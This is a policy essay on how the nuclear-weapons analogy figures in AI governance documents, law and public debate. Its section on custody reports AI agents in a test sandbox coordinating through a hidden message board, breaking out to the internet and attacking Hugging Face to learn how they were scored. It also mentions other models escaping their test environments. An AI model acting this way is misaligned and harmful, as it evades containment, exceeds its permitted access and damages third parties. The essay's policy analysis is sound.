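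Both recommendations have a Cold War precedent because the superpowers protected their missiles and left their cities exposed. With their missiles safe, they had no need to fire early, and the danger to their cities gave them strong reason not to start a war. If a country would need a data center to defend itself after an attack, as it would its missile silos, protecting the data center should calm both sides. But if the data center could produce a superintelligence able to disarm the rival, protecting it would alarm the rival as much as building a perfect missile shield. The same data center might serve either purpose, and a rival would have trouble telling which.

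## Nuclear words in AI policy documents since 2023

The phrase "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is plainly adapted from the nuclear term "mutual assured destruction". Official documents on AI seldom borrow so openly, but many of them contain words that nuclear diplomats also use, such as "dual-use", "safeguards" and "verification". Counting these words would be a misleading way to judge whether nuclear history has shaped AI policy, because the total would combine four groups of words that are evidence of quite different things.

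| Group | Examples | What its use shows |
|---|---|---|
| Literal references | Nuclear weapons, nuclear launch decisions | The drafters think AI could affect nuclear danger |
| Export-control terms | Dual-use | The drafters see both useful and dangerous uses |
| Arms-control terms | Nonproliferation, verification, safeguards, red lines | Perhaps a nuclear model, though most of these words are common elsewhere |
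| Named models | Manhattan Project, IAEA | The drafters are comparing AI with a nuclear episode |

A nuclear reference amounts to a comparison on its own only when it names a model for AI policy to follow. An official can fear that a chatbot could help someone build a bomb without claiming that a chatbot is like a bomb.

### Six hits and no comparison

The Federal Register published President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). From its first section through its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the order uses the word "nuclear" once, "dual-use" once and "safeguards" four times.

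A search for nuclear words would find six in the document, but only one refers to anything nuclear. The document lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons among the dangers of powerful models. It uses "safeguards" to mean protections against fraud and bias, measures for using technology responsibly, and filters that keep users away from a model's dangerous abilities. It doesn't compare AI with nuclear technology, and its appeal to history, "past eras of rapid change", isn't specific to the nuclear era.

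A count of nuclear words also treats copied wording as independent evidence. Biden's executive order addresses models that make it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, uses the same four verbs in the same order, then turns to the automated discovery of software flaws, as the American order does. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, mentions lower barriers to designing, acquiring and using such weapons. The three governments may all be worried, but the wording probably spread from one AI document to the next, with little of it drawn from nuclear law.

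Counting words in the press can mislead, because nuclear weapons and AI often come up at the same meeting. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, their declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions both subjects without comparing them. AI appears only in a remark by Trump, who said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

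In the United States, "AI" is now an unreliable search term. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead and declared that it "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old name, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. For now, the new name covers the same technology. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* traces the definition to a section of the US Code that Biden's order had also used. Counts of "super intelligence" in federal documents will therefore rise sharply from that date because of the renaming.

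### Nuclear weapons as one danger among several

Literal references are the most common kind in American security documents. Biden's order told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. His national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 gave the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, 120 days to work toward rapid tests of whether models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks.

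The choice of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency to test AI probably reflects expertise and secrecy law more than a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The same memorandum gave classified tests of hacking ability to the National Security Agency, whose staff know about hacking. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, so only people with the right clearance can write a realistic test question about it or judge whether a model has answered correctly.

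Other literal references concern launch decisions. A framework that accompanied the 2024 memorandum forbids American agencies to use AI in a way that removes human involvement from a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on a similar principle three weeks later. In February 2023 the State Department had included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions in its draft declaration on military AI, but it dropped the promise from the version that dozens of countries endorsed that November.

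The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 does not explicitly mention anything nuclear. Its signatories named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern. They promised to identify risks together and support safety research, but gave no one the power to inspect anything. The text includes no nuclear model for governing AI, but because so many governments had to agree on it, the omission doesn't show what any one of them thought about such models.

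### Two words that changed their meaning

"Dual-use" and "safeguards" both have precise meanings in nuclear trade and law, and both mean something else in most AI documents.

In export control, a dual-use item is one that has both civilian and military uses. A triggered spark gap, for instance, is a fast electrical switch that hospitals use in machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also set off a nuclear weapon. In 1978, the US Congress told officials to control exports of ordinary goods that could help a country make nuclear explosives. In 1992, after inspectors had learned how much industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its bomb program, the main exporting countries agreed on a common list of such goods. Licensing officers mostly want to know who the buyer is and what they will do with the item.

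By the time of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "dual-use" had come to describe what a model can do, regardless of who buys or has it. The order calls a model a "dual-use foundation model" if it has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many fields and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition doesn't mention military use, and one of its three examples is a model that evades human control through deception, which describes the model's own behavior rather than how someone uses it.

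The nuclear comparison returned to trade law in January 2025 with the Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The department wanted to require licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Eighteen close partners would have faced almost no limits on chips. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, would have received none, and all other countries would have faced a cap. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

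Each control in the American export rules has a stated reason, and "nuclear nonproliferation" is one of the options. The Commerce Department, whose officials knew that category best, instead put AI chips under "regional stability", which had covered military equipment and other goods for decades.

"Dual-use" is still a loose term, which can accompany a licensing requirement in one document and a voluntary request in another. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that an order Trump signed in June 2026 treats advanced AI systems as "potential dual-use tools", which is a reason for the government to examine them early. The order sets up voluntary reviews but does not require licenses.

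The meaning of "safeguards" has changed more. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty it means the IAEA's accounting and inspections, but in AI documents it usually refers to the developer's own protections, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

| | IAEA safeguards | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies them | An outside inspectorate | Usually the developer |
| Whom they guard against | A government that might cheat | A user who might do harm, or the model itself |
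| What they do | Detect a violation | Prevent or block an act |
| Who learns of a failure | The agency's board, and then other governments | Often only the developer |

Anthropic's August 2025 post "Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership" describes a program, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, that scans chatbot conversations for worrying questions about nuclear weapons. In early tests it classified 96 percent of conversations correctly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, "safeguards" are checks by an outside body, the IAEA, which sends inspectors. Anthropic's program may be a good protection, but it is nearly the opposite of safeguards in that sense, because the company monitors its users and is not itself inspected by a body like the IAEA.

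Biden's drafters put little trust in safeguards of this kind. Their definition counts a model as dual-use even if its developer has added technical safeguards against misuse. Someone who moves between the two fields could easily miss that outsiders check a safeguarded reactor but may never have seen a safeguarded model.

The meaning of "verification" has loosened in a similar way. Biden's order called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do. The Finnish–Norwegian call of September 2026 is closer to arms control. Its signatories want an institution that could "enable verification", but they don't define what it would verify. Biden's order used "nonproliferation" in its ordinary nuclear sense, listing it among the security problems to test for. When officials wrote a rule to limit the spread of AI itself, they called it a framework for diffusion.

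The term "red lines" appears more often in appeals than in law. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without permission or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Their statement, which could not bind any government, opened with an explicit nuclear comparison, recalling how scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe.

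### Where named models appear

The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 invokes the Manhattan Project, which is the clearest example of a nuclear comparison in a binding American document. The closest comparison in the AI Action Plan is to the space race.

The Genesis order uses the name "Manhattan Project" in its opening section to express urgency. Without the name, the order would still set up the same computing platform at the same laboratories with the same deadlines. The literal nuclear references in the 2024 memorandum have more effect, because without them it would not have ordered the Energy Department to test for nuclear risks.

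Scholars name nuclear models much more freely. The works that Hatz reviews include "Chips for Peace", which is Cullen O'Keefe's version of Atoms for Peace, and "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI if they accept rules on its use and share the benefits with other countries. Another work considers "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks that prevent unauthorized people from arming a warhead.

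One reason these names seldom appear in American documents is that the government opposes what most of them stand for. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios called for "the rejection of global governance" in favor of AI sovereignty, seven months before he took the same position at the UN Security Council. An administration with that view will use the Manhattan Project as a comparison for AI, but not the IAEA.

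China has been more open to a new institution. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN about setting one up, but doesn't name the IAEA as the model. It also urges major powers in particular to be careful with military AI, and objects to exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. States without nuclear weapons have long made a similar complaint about nuclear export controls.

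Some of the relevant wording isn't public. On September 9, 2026, a group of organizations asked Trump to release the framework for reviewing frontier models under his June order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a "confidential process" that gives the government priority access. Parts of the 2024 memorandum are also classified, and people who work on nuclear weapons may well have had more influence on those than on the published text.

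### The White House accord

Three weeks after the coalition's letter, Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main provisions. Each company promises four things:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that keep models from hacking into systems.
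2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks them again.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The list of threats leaves out nuclear weapons, although American officials had been including them in such lists for three years. The drafters may have thought the other dangers more urgent after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers. The phrase "areas like" also allows for threats the list doesn't name.

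The US AI accord shares with arms control the idea that an outsider should check, but little else. Each company finds its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor reports to the company's board, whereas an IAEA inspector's findings go to a board of governments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord as a single page that nobody can enforce in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

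The accord follows the pattern of corporate accounting, in which public companies have internal financial controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. That system has been useful, and an outside auditor is more than most AI companies had before. But Enron, the energy company that hid its debts until it collapsed in 2001, had the same system and paid its outside auditor large fees. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. The AI accord has no equivalent yet, though its signatories accept that its steps might later become law.

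Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Alex Karp of Palantir, who had called AI weapons "Our Oppenheimer Moment" three years earlier, did not sign either.

### Did the comparison shape any policy?

Evidence that nuclear policy influenced an AI policy document comes in three grades. The drafters may cite a nuclear precedent in the document. They may have worked on nuclear policy, or given the job to a nuclear institution. In the third grade, their policy may only resemble a nuclear one.

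The EU's AI Act is a useful test of whether nuclear words in a policy document show nuclear influence, because the origin of its design is undisputed. European product law requires makers of toys, elevators and medical devices to assess risks, follow technical standards and attach a "CE" mark before selling their products. The Act cites this law by name and extends its procedures to high-risk AI systems, which must carry the same mark. It also contains a literal nuclear reference and uses the word "safeguards" dozens of times, mostly for protections of people's rights. Counting these words would suggest that nuclear law had some influence on the Act, even though its procedures came from product safety law.

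No government has copied the mechanisms of a nuclear treaty into an AI document in this way. The table shows how the three grades apply to the main texts.

| Document | What it does | Best evidence of a nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Requires reports and tests | Shared institution: the Energy Department |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Promises joint work on risks | None |
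| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Assigns tests to agencies | Shared institution: the nuclear weapons agency |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (since rescinded) | Licenses chips and weights | Resemblance |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Would require tests before release | Shared institution: the Energy Department |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Funds and organizes research | Explicit citation, for urgency |
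| White House accord, September 2026 | Sets company controls and audits | None |

The bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025 comes closest to making AI an Energy Department matter. Developers could not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without going through the department's evaluation program, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for Congress, including possible nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely. The arrangement resembles that of 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, an ancestor of today's Energy Department. But the bill cites no nuclear precedent, and the senators could have picked the department just because it owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and can run classified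 tests.

The diffusion rule's resemblance to nuclear trade controls is the most intriguing. The rule sorted countries into those with nearly unrestricted access to chips, those with limits and those with none, and governments could double their ceiling by signing security assurances with Washington. American law likewise requires a formal agreement before a country can buy a reactor. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published six months earlier, proposed limiting chip sales to countries that stayed outside an agreement. The timing is consistent with the paper having influenced the rule, but equally consistent with Commerce officials continuing what they had done since 1949, when the United States and its allies began to coordinate which goods the Soviet bloc could buy. The origin of compute thresholds, often described as AI's version of counting uranium, is similarly hard to trace.

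In two cases, the people or offices behind AI policy documents suggest a link to earlier thinking about nuclear weapons. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, published in March 2024, that compared the possible effect of advanced AI on world security with the introduction of nuclear weapons. It recommended criminal penalties for training models above a certain size. The report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views, and no such ban followed. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, had earlier written a book that applied the security dilemma to hacking. He certainly knew the Cold War literature, but it is unclear whether it influenced the text of the order or the memorandum.

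The best-documented outside influence on Biden's order may be the film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched it at Camp David that summer and had come away with more to worry about. Reed didn't claim that the film changed the order's text. Showing that it did would require drafts and internal memos, and the public can't request the Biden White House's records until January 2030.

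Hatz describes the nuclear analogy as influential, but her review can't establish how influential it is. She selected 43 works because they draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so the review can show how scholars use that history but not how often policymakers rely on it. The documents alone make clear that nuclear institutions have shaped how the United States tests for nuclear risks from AI. There is no good evidence that a nuclear comparison decided the content of any of the seven texts above.

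### Do nuclear comparisons persuade people?

A comparison could still matter by changing what voters and legislators will accept. People usually cite Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky's 2011 experiment, which described crime as a "beast" or a "virus". In one version, the descriptions differed only in that word, and 71 percent of the beast group wanted more enforcement, against 54 percent of the virus group. Hardly any readers thought the metaphor had affected them. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone.

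Gerard Steen and two colleagues tried to reproduce the result in 2014. They ran four experiments and added a version of the text with no metaphor, which the original study had lacked. In two of the experiments, they also asked people's opinions before the reading. The metaphor made no difference, and people became more supportive of enforcement after reading any version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with two more experiments, which found the effect again. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study and that the old measures therefore no longer worked well.

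Reviews that pool many experiments suggest that metaphors are slightly more persuasive than plain language. A 2002 review by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found an average correlation of 0.07 between reading a metaphor and being persuaded. That is roughly equivalent to 53.5 percent of people agreeing with a proposal after reading a metaphor and 46.5 percent agreeing after reading plain language. A seven-point difference could decide a close vote, but not every metaphor can be expected to have that much effect.

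Metaphors for crime are also only loosely related to historical precedents. Thomas Gilovich tested something closer in 1981, when he asked political science students what the United States should do about an invented country under threat from its neighbor. He planted irrelevant details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in one version and in small boats in the other. Students who read the Second World War version favored stronger intervention, though they did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did. A precedent can apparently affect judgment even when nobody has argued for it. The sample was small, and the students lacked the staff and intelligence reports that officials have.

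Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested something close to the race framing on 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Each person read a nationalist message about keeping ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could lead to war, an appeal to common humanity, or no message, and then rated two policies, investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. Most messages had little effect. The warning about war lowered agreement with military investment by about a quarter but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The correlation between the two ratings was only −0.05, so people did not see the policies as competing.

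That experiment can't show the effect of the phrase "arms race", because the questions themselves used it and everybody saw it. The experiment tested messages about a race's dangers and purposes. The survey also took place four years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had strong views on AI.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether comparing AI with nuclear weapons changes people's policy views. A 2023 Rethink Priorities poll found that nearly six in ten Americans agreed with the 22-word statement that set AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But every respondent saw the nuclear comparison, so there is no way to know how many would have agreed without it. An experiment to test this would be easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same description of AI, add a comparison to nuclear weapons, nuclear power, electricity or nothing, and then ask about licensing and export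 limits. They would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a seven-point difference.

There is almost as little evidence on how often people hear such comparisons. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI from 2012 to 2019. The number of articles that described AI as a competition rose, but their share of all articles about AI fell. The study ended before the comparisons became common in Washington. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for congressional hearings since 2023, or one that counts comparisons with the bomb, the power station and the Cold War separately.

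## Objections to the nuclear comparison as a whole

Some critics want people to stop comparing AI with nuclear technology altogether, though for different reasons. Technology investors fear that the comparison will bring too much government control over AI, while researchers who study AI's effects on workers and minorities think the comparison helps AI companies avoid scrutiny.

### Math and code

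Marc Andreessen published the best-known case against AI fears in June 2023. He wrote it because "a hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). Andreessen (2023) describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He argues that plutonium is hard to obtain, but that AI is made of math and code, which anyone can learn from free courses, so only an oppressive state could stop it from spreading.

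In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen also asks what observation would prove the warnings of extinction false. According to SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, he divides the people who warn about AI into sincere "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" who profit from the alarm. The terms come from Prohibition, when smugglers gained from a ban that religious reformers had wanted. His "Bootleggers" are AI executives who would welcome licensing rules that kept out smaller competitors.

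Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, shares this suspicion. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. In May 2024 he wrote that nobody had a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared planning to control superintelligence to worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that crossed oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

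Nvidia's Jensen Huang has the simplest objection. In remarks reported by Tom's Hardware, he said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his own children, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and warns that an overreaction could slow AI adoption and weaken the United States.

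Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb, but quantity matters. Many homes have a smoke detector containing a speck of radioactive americium, and nobody concludes from this that governments should stop tracking plutonium. One graphics card in a teenager's computer is likewise little guide to whether to regulate a hundred thousand chips in one building.

Andreessen's demand for a testable claim is fair, and the 2023 statement on extinction did not meet it. But his own claim that AI is "controlled by people" is also testable. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers although nobody had told them to. The attack counts against his claim, though it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone. The agents broke in even though, as LeCun argues, they may lack something a cat has.

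Andreessen also uses nuclear history selectively. In his first 2023 essay, he calls a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all and recommends Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy of "We win, they lose". In his second, on the website of his firm, a16z, he lists Oppenheimer, a real person whose bombs worked, with the fictional Frankenstein and Terminator as versions of a myth that "haunts our nightmares".

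### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI can do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they predict that it will change the world about as much as electricity did, and over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and then reorganize their work around them. They reject nonproliferation for AI on roughly these grounds:

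1. Many people know how to train capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so keeping models in a few hands would take more and more surveillance.
2. If everyone depended on a few licensed models, a flaw in one of them would affect everybody at once.
3. A model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. An email that asks customers to click on a link may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it.
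4. Defenses therefore belong mostly where the harm would occur, in email filters, browsers and banks.

They call this policy resilience, by which they mean preparing society to cope with attacks and accidents that nobody has managed to prevent.

The argument is strong for fraud and for much of cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while a company can repair its software in days. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would put more emphasis on checking orders for synthetic DNA, which helps only if nearly every supplier does it. Their forecast also assumes that people set the pace of change, but companies now report that AI is speeding up AI research.

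Resilience and nonproliferation can also work together for a while, and a restriction on access can be useful even if it is temporary. War on the Rocks mentions that Anthropic at first shared its model Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted organizations, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes keeping the nuclear comparison for rare catastrophes and using the Industrial Revolution and the history of computing for everything else. Its tests of whether AI is still a normal technology include whether systems improve their own training without human oversight and whether harm is growing faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it. Under this approach, a government could license a few extreme systems without requiring licenses for ordinary ones such as accounting software.

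### Harm that is already happening

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the researchers who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots", think talk of catastrophe is part of the problem. In March 2023, they and two co-authors responded to the open letter asking for a six-month pause by writing that harm comes from the people and companies deploying AI now. They named exploited workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat people who fear AI and people who promote it as alike, since both exaggerate what it can do. By this reasoning, comparing a chatbot to a bomb makes the company's product seem more powerful than it is and shifts blame from the company to the machine.

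Chatham House made a similar complaint in June 2023. It found "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI and argued that hypothetical dangers were drawing attention away from harm to ethnic minorities and people in poorer countries. It preferred the model of the US Food and Drug Administration, with releases in stages, audits and risk assessments. But it was less strict about evidence on nuclear weapons, claiming that fewer than 100 of them could destroy the conditions for human life. RAND's later study of extinction risk contradicts that claim.

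The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of catastrophe displaces other worries about AI. In three experiments published in 2025, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence against displacement among the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time for hearings.

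The charge of exaggeration is harder to test. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, makes a narrower version of it. It objects to comparing AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, because that invites the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous behavior of the arms race. It compares AI to nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. Scientists worked out that danger only in the 1980s, decades after the bomb was built. Harm from AI could also be slow and indirect, which is a reason to monitor a model's effects after release as well as test it beforehand.

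Gebru, Bender and Andreessen all suspect that fear of AI serves the largest companies, but they draw different conclusions about whether to regulate. Andreessen thinks the government should stay out, while Gebru and Bender want regulators to make companies disclose what they have built and answer for its effects.

### What a nuclear regulator would ask

Heidy Khlaaf assessed safety-critical systems, including nuclear plants, before she worked on AI. She doubts predictions of extinction, but she takes the dangers of unsafe software seriously and thinks nuclear power has useful lessons. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an essay for Time in October 2023, she criticized AI leaders for comparing their products to nuclear technology without accepting the scrutiny that nuclear engineers face.

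A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that a plant is safe before running it. The operator lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely each failure is, and provides several layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. American regulators aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage. If all of the roughly 94 American reactors were at that limit, one core would be seriously damaged about every 106 years on average.

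AI companies couldn't produce such a number today. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because they have records of thousands of pumps doing the same job, but a general-purpose model does a different job for every user. In another paper from 2023, Khlaaf proposes assessing a system for a defined use, as engineers do with self-driving cars that may operate only on certain roads and in certain weather. A hospital's diagnostic tool could pass such a test even if nobody can certify the underlying model for every purpose. But this approach doesn't cover dangers in the model itself, such as an ability to break into computers, that exist whatever use its maker intended.

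People also draw opposite policies from comparing AI with nuclear power. Andreessen blames excessive caution for the shortage of nuclear power stations in the West and considers it one of the worst mistakes of his lifetime. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have, so he has a point about the harm caution can do. But the industry also lost public support because of accidents, and Khlaaf would say that a developer who skips safety work risks the same outcome.

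### Custody, control and the Hugging Face incident

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nonproliferation, compares how governments look after warheads with how companies handle AI models. She first notes that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and that the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning about power in one person's hands. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while AI executives answer to investors.

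Those protections are weaker than they look because a nuclear crisis may last only minutes. Deciding whether to release an AI model takes weeks or months, so there would be more time for an outside check. That difference strengthens Gibbons's case for rules that bind every company.

Her main point concerns "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Soldiers guard the warheads, and technical locks prevent unauthorized use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

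Gibbons uses the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to show how hard surety would be for AI. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in a "sandbox", a closed system meant to have no internet access. She says the designers believed the assigned task was impossible. The agents turned an OpenAI repository into a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed teams. They then exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face for information to help with the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

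Nobody stole these models or ordered the attack. Surety for warheads is designed to prevent theft, accidents and unauthorized access, but it doesn't have to stop a warhead from escaping on its own. Gibbons concludes that surety is "a much easier task" for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. She recommends stricter sandboxes and limits on AI that improves itself, and says that protecting the public may require delaying the release of more capable models.

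The nuclear standard is imperfect too. In August 2007 an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing. The next year, the defense secretary removed the Air Force's top general and top civilian, partly because of the incident. Gibbons sees few comparable consequences for AI executives.

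A larger difficulty is that a warhead serves its purpose in storage, while a model is useful only when people use it. A company can therefore have full surety for a model it is still testing, but full surety after release would mean having no product. Gibbons's argument is strongest when applied to unreleased models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did escape during a test.

### The general differences

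Most critics cite the same few differences between AI and nuclear weapons, each of which is a good objection to some policies but irrelevant to others.

| Difference | Conclusion it defeats | Conclusion it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a general-purpose technology | Governments should restrict AI as a whole | They should restrict particular uses or the most dangerous models |
| AI is software, while bombs need scarce material | Inspectors can account for every copy of a model | They can track large groups of chips, and companies can guard unreleased models |
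| Companies develop AI, while states developed the bomb | A treaty between governments is enough | Governments should license or inspect companies at home |
| AI has had no Hiroshima | Countries already agree on what they must prevent | They should prepare tests, warnings and draft rules now |
| AI systems can act on their own | Controlling the people with access is enough | Developers should contain and monitor the systems too |

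*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) makes the fullest argument from the first two. Horowitz and Kahn point out that AI is "not a weapon at all" and that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. They recommend standards bodies and regulators such as the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This is sensible for most AI, but chemistry is a general-purpose science too, and governments still inspect plants that could make the ingredients of nerve gas.

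Horowitz and Kahn contrast chips with plutonium and enriched uranium, which few countries can obtain. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the hard part is enriching it, which takes industrial skill, as does making advanced chips. Their better evidence is that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese firms may learn to make their own. They accept that export controls can buy time, so their objection applies to a plan to keep AI away from China permanently, but not to one that uses the delay to prepare.

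They add that even a single old warhead transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees. If they are right, a country doesn't gain security just by "having" AI. They acknowledge that superintelligence might be an exception.

The third difference is complicated by the fact that private profit also drove the nuclear arms race, though contractors could not sell warheads to the public. The historian Adam Tooze, in a column that Al Bayan translated into Arabic, contrasts the state-run Manhattan Project with AI executives who have enormous conflicts of interest. But he also cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of the money went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026)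 argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework, as was also true of nuclear weapons.

A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported models that left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed officials, but the essay argues that they probably won't sustain political pressure, because they were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. That forecast is reasonable, but Hiroshima didn't produce an agreement either, since the Baruch Plan failed. A frightening near miss can be enough to prompt a modest step, as when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon went off.

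### Was nuclear control a success?

The Foreign Affairs essay also objects that people who want to copy nuclear governance overrate it. Many countries went without the bomb for reasons that had little to do with treaties or inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them as apartheid ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not stop countries that were determined to have the bomb, and China and France joined it only in 1992.

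Avoiding nuclear war also took luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Digi24's Romanian summary of the essay is headlined *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* ("Luck can run out").

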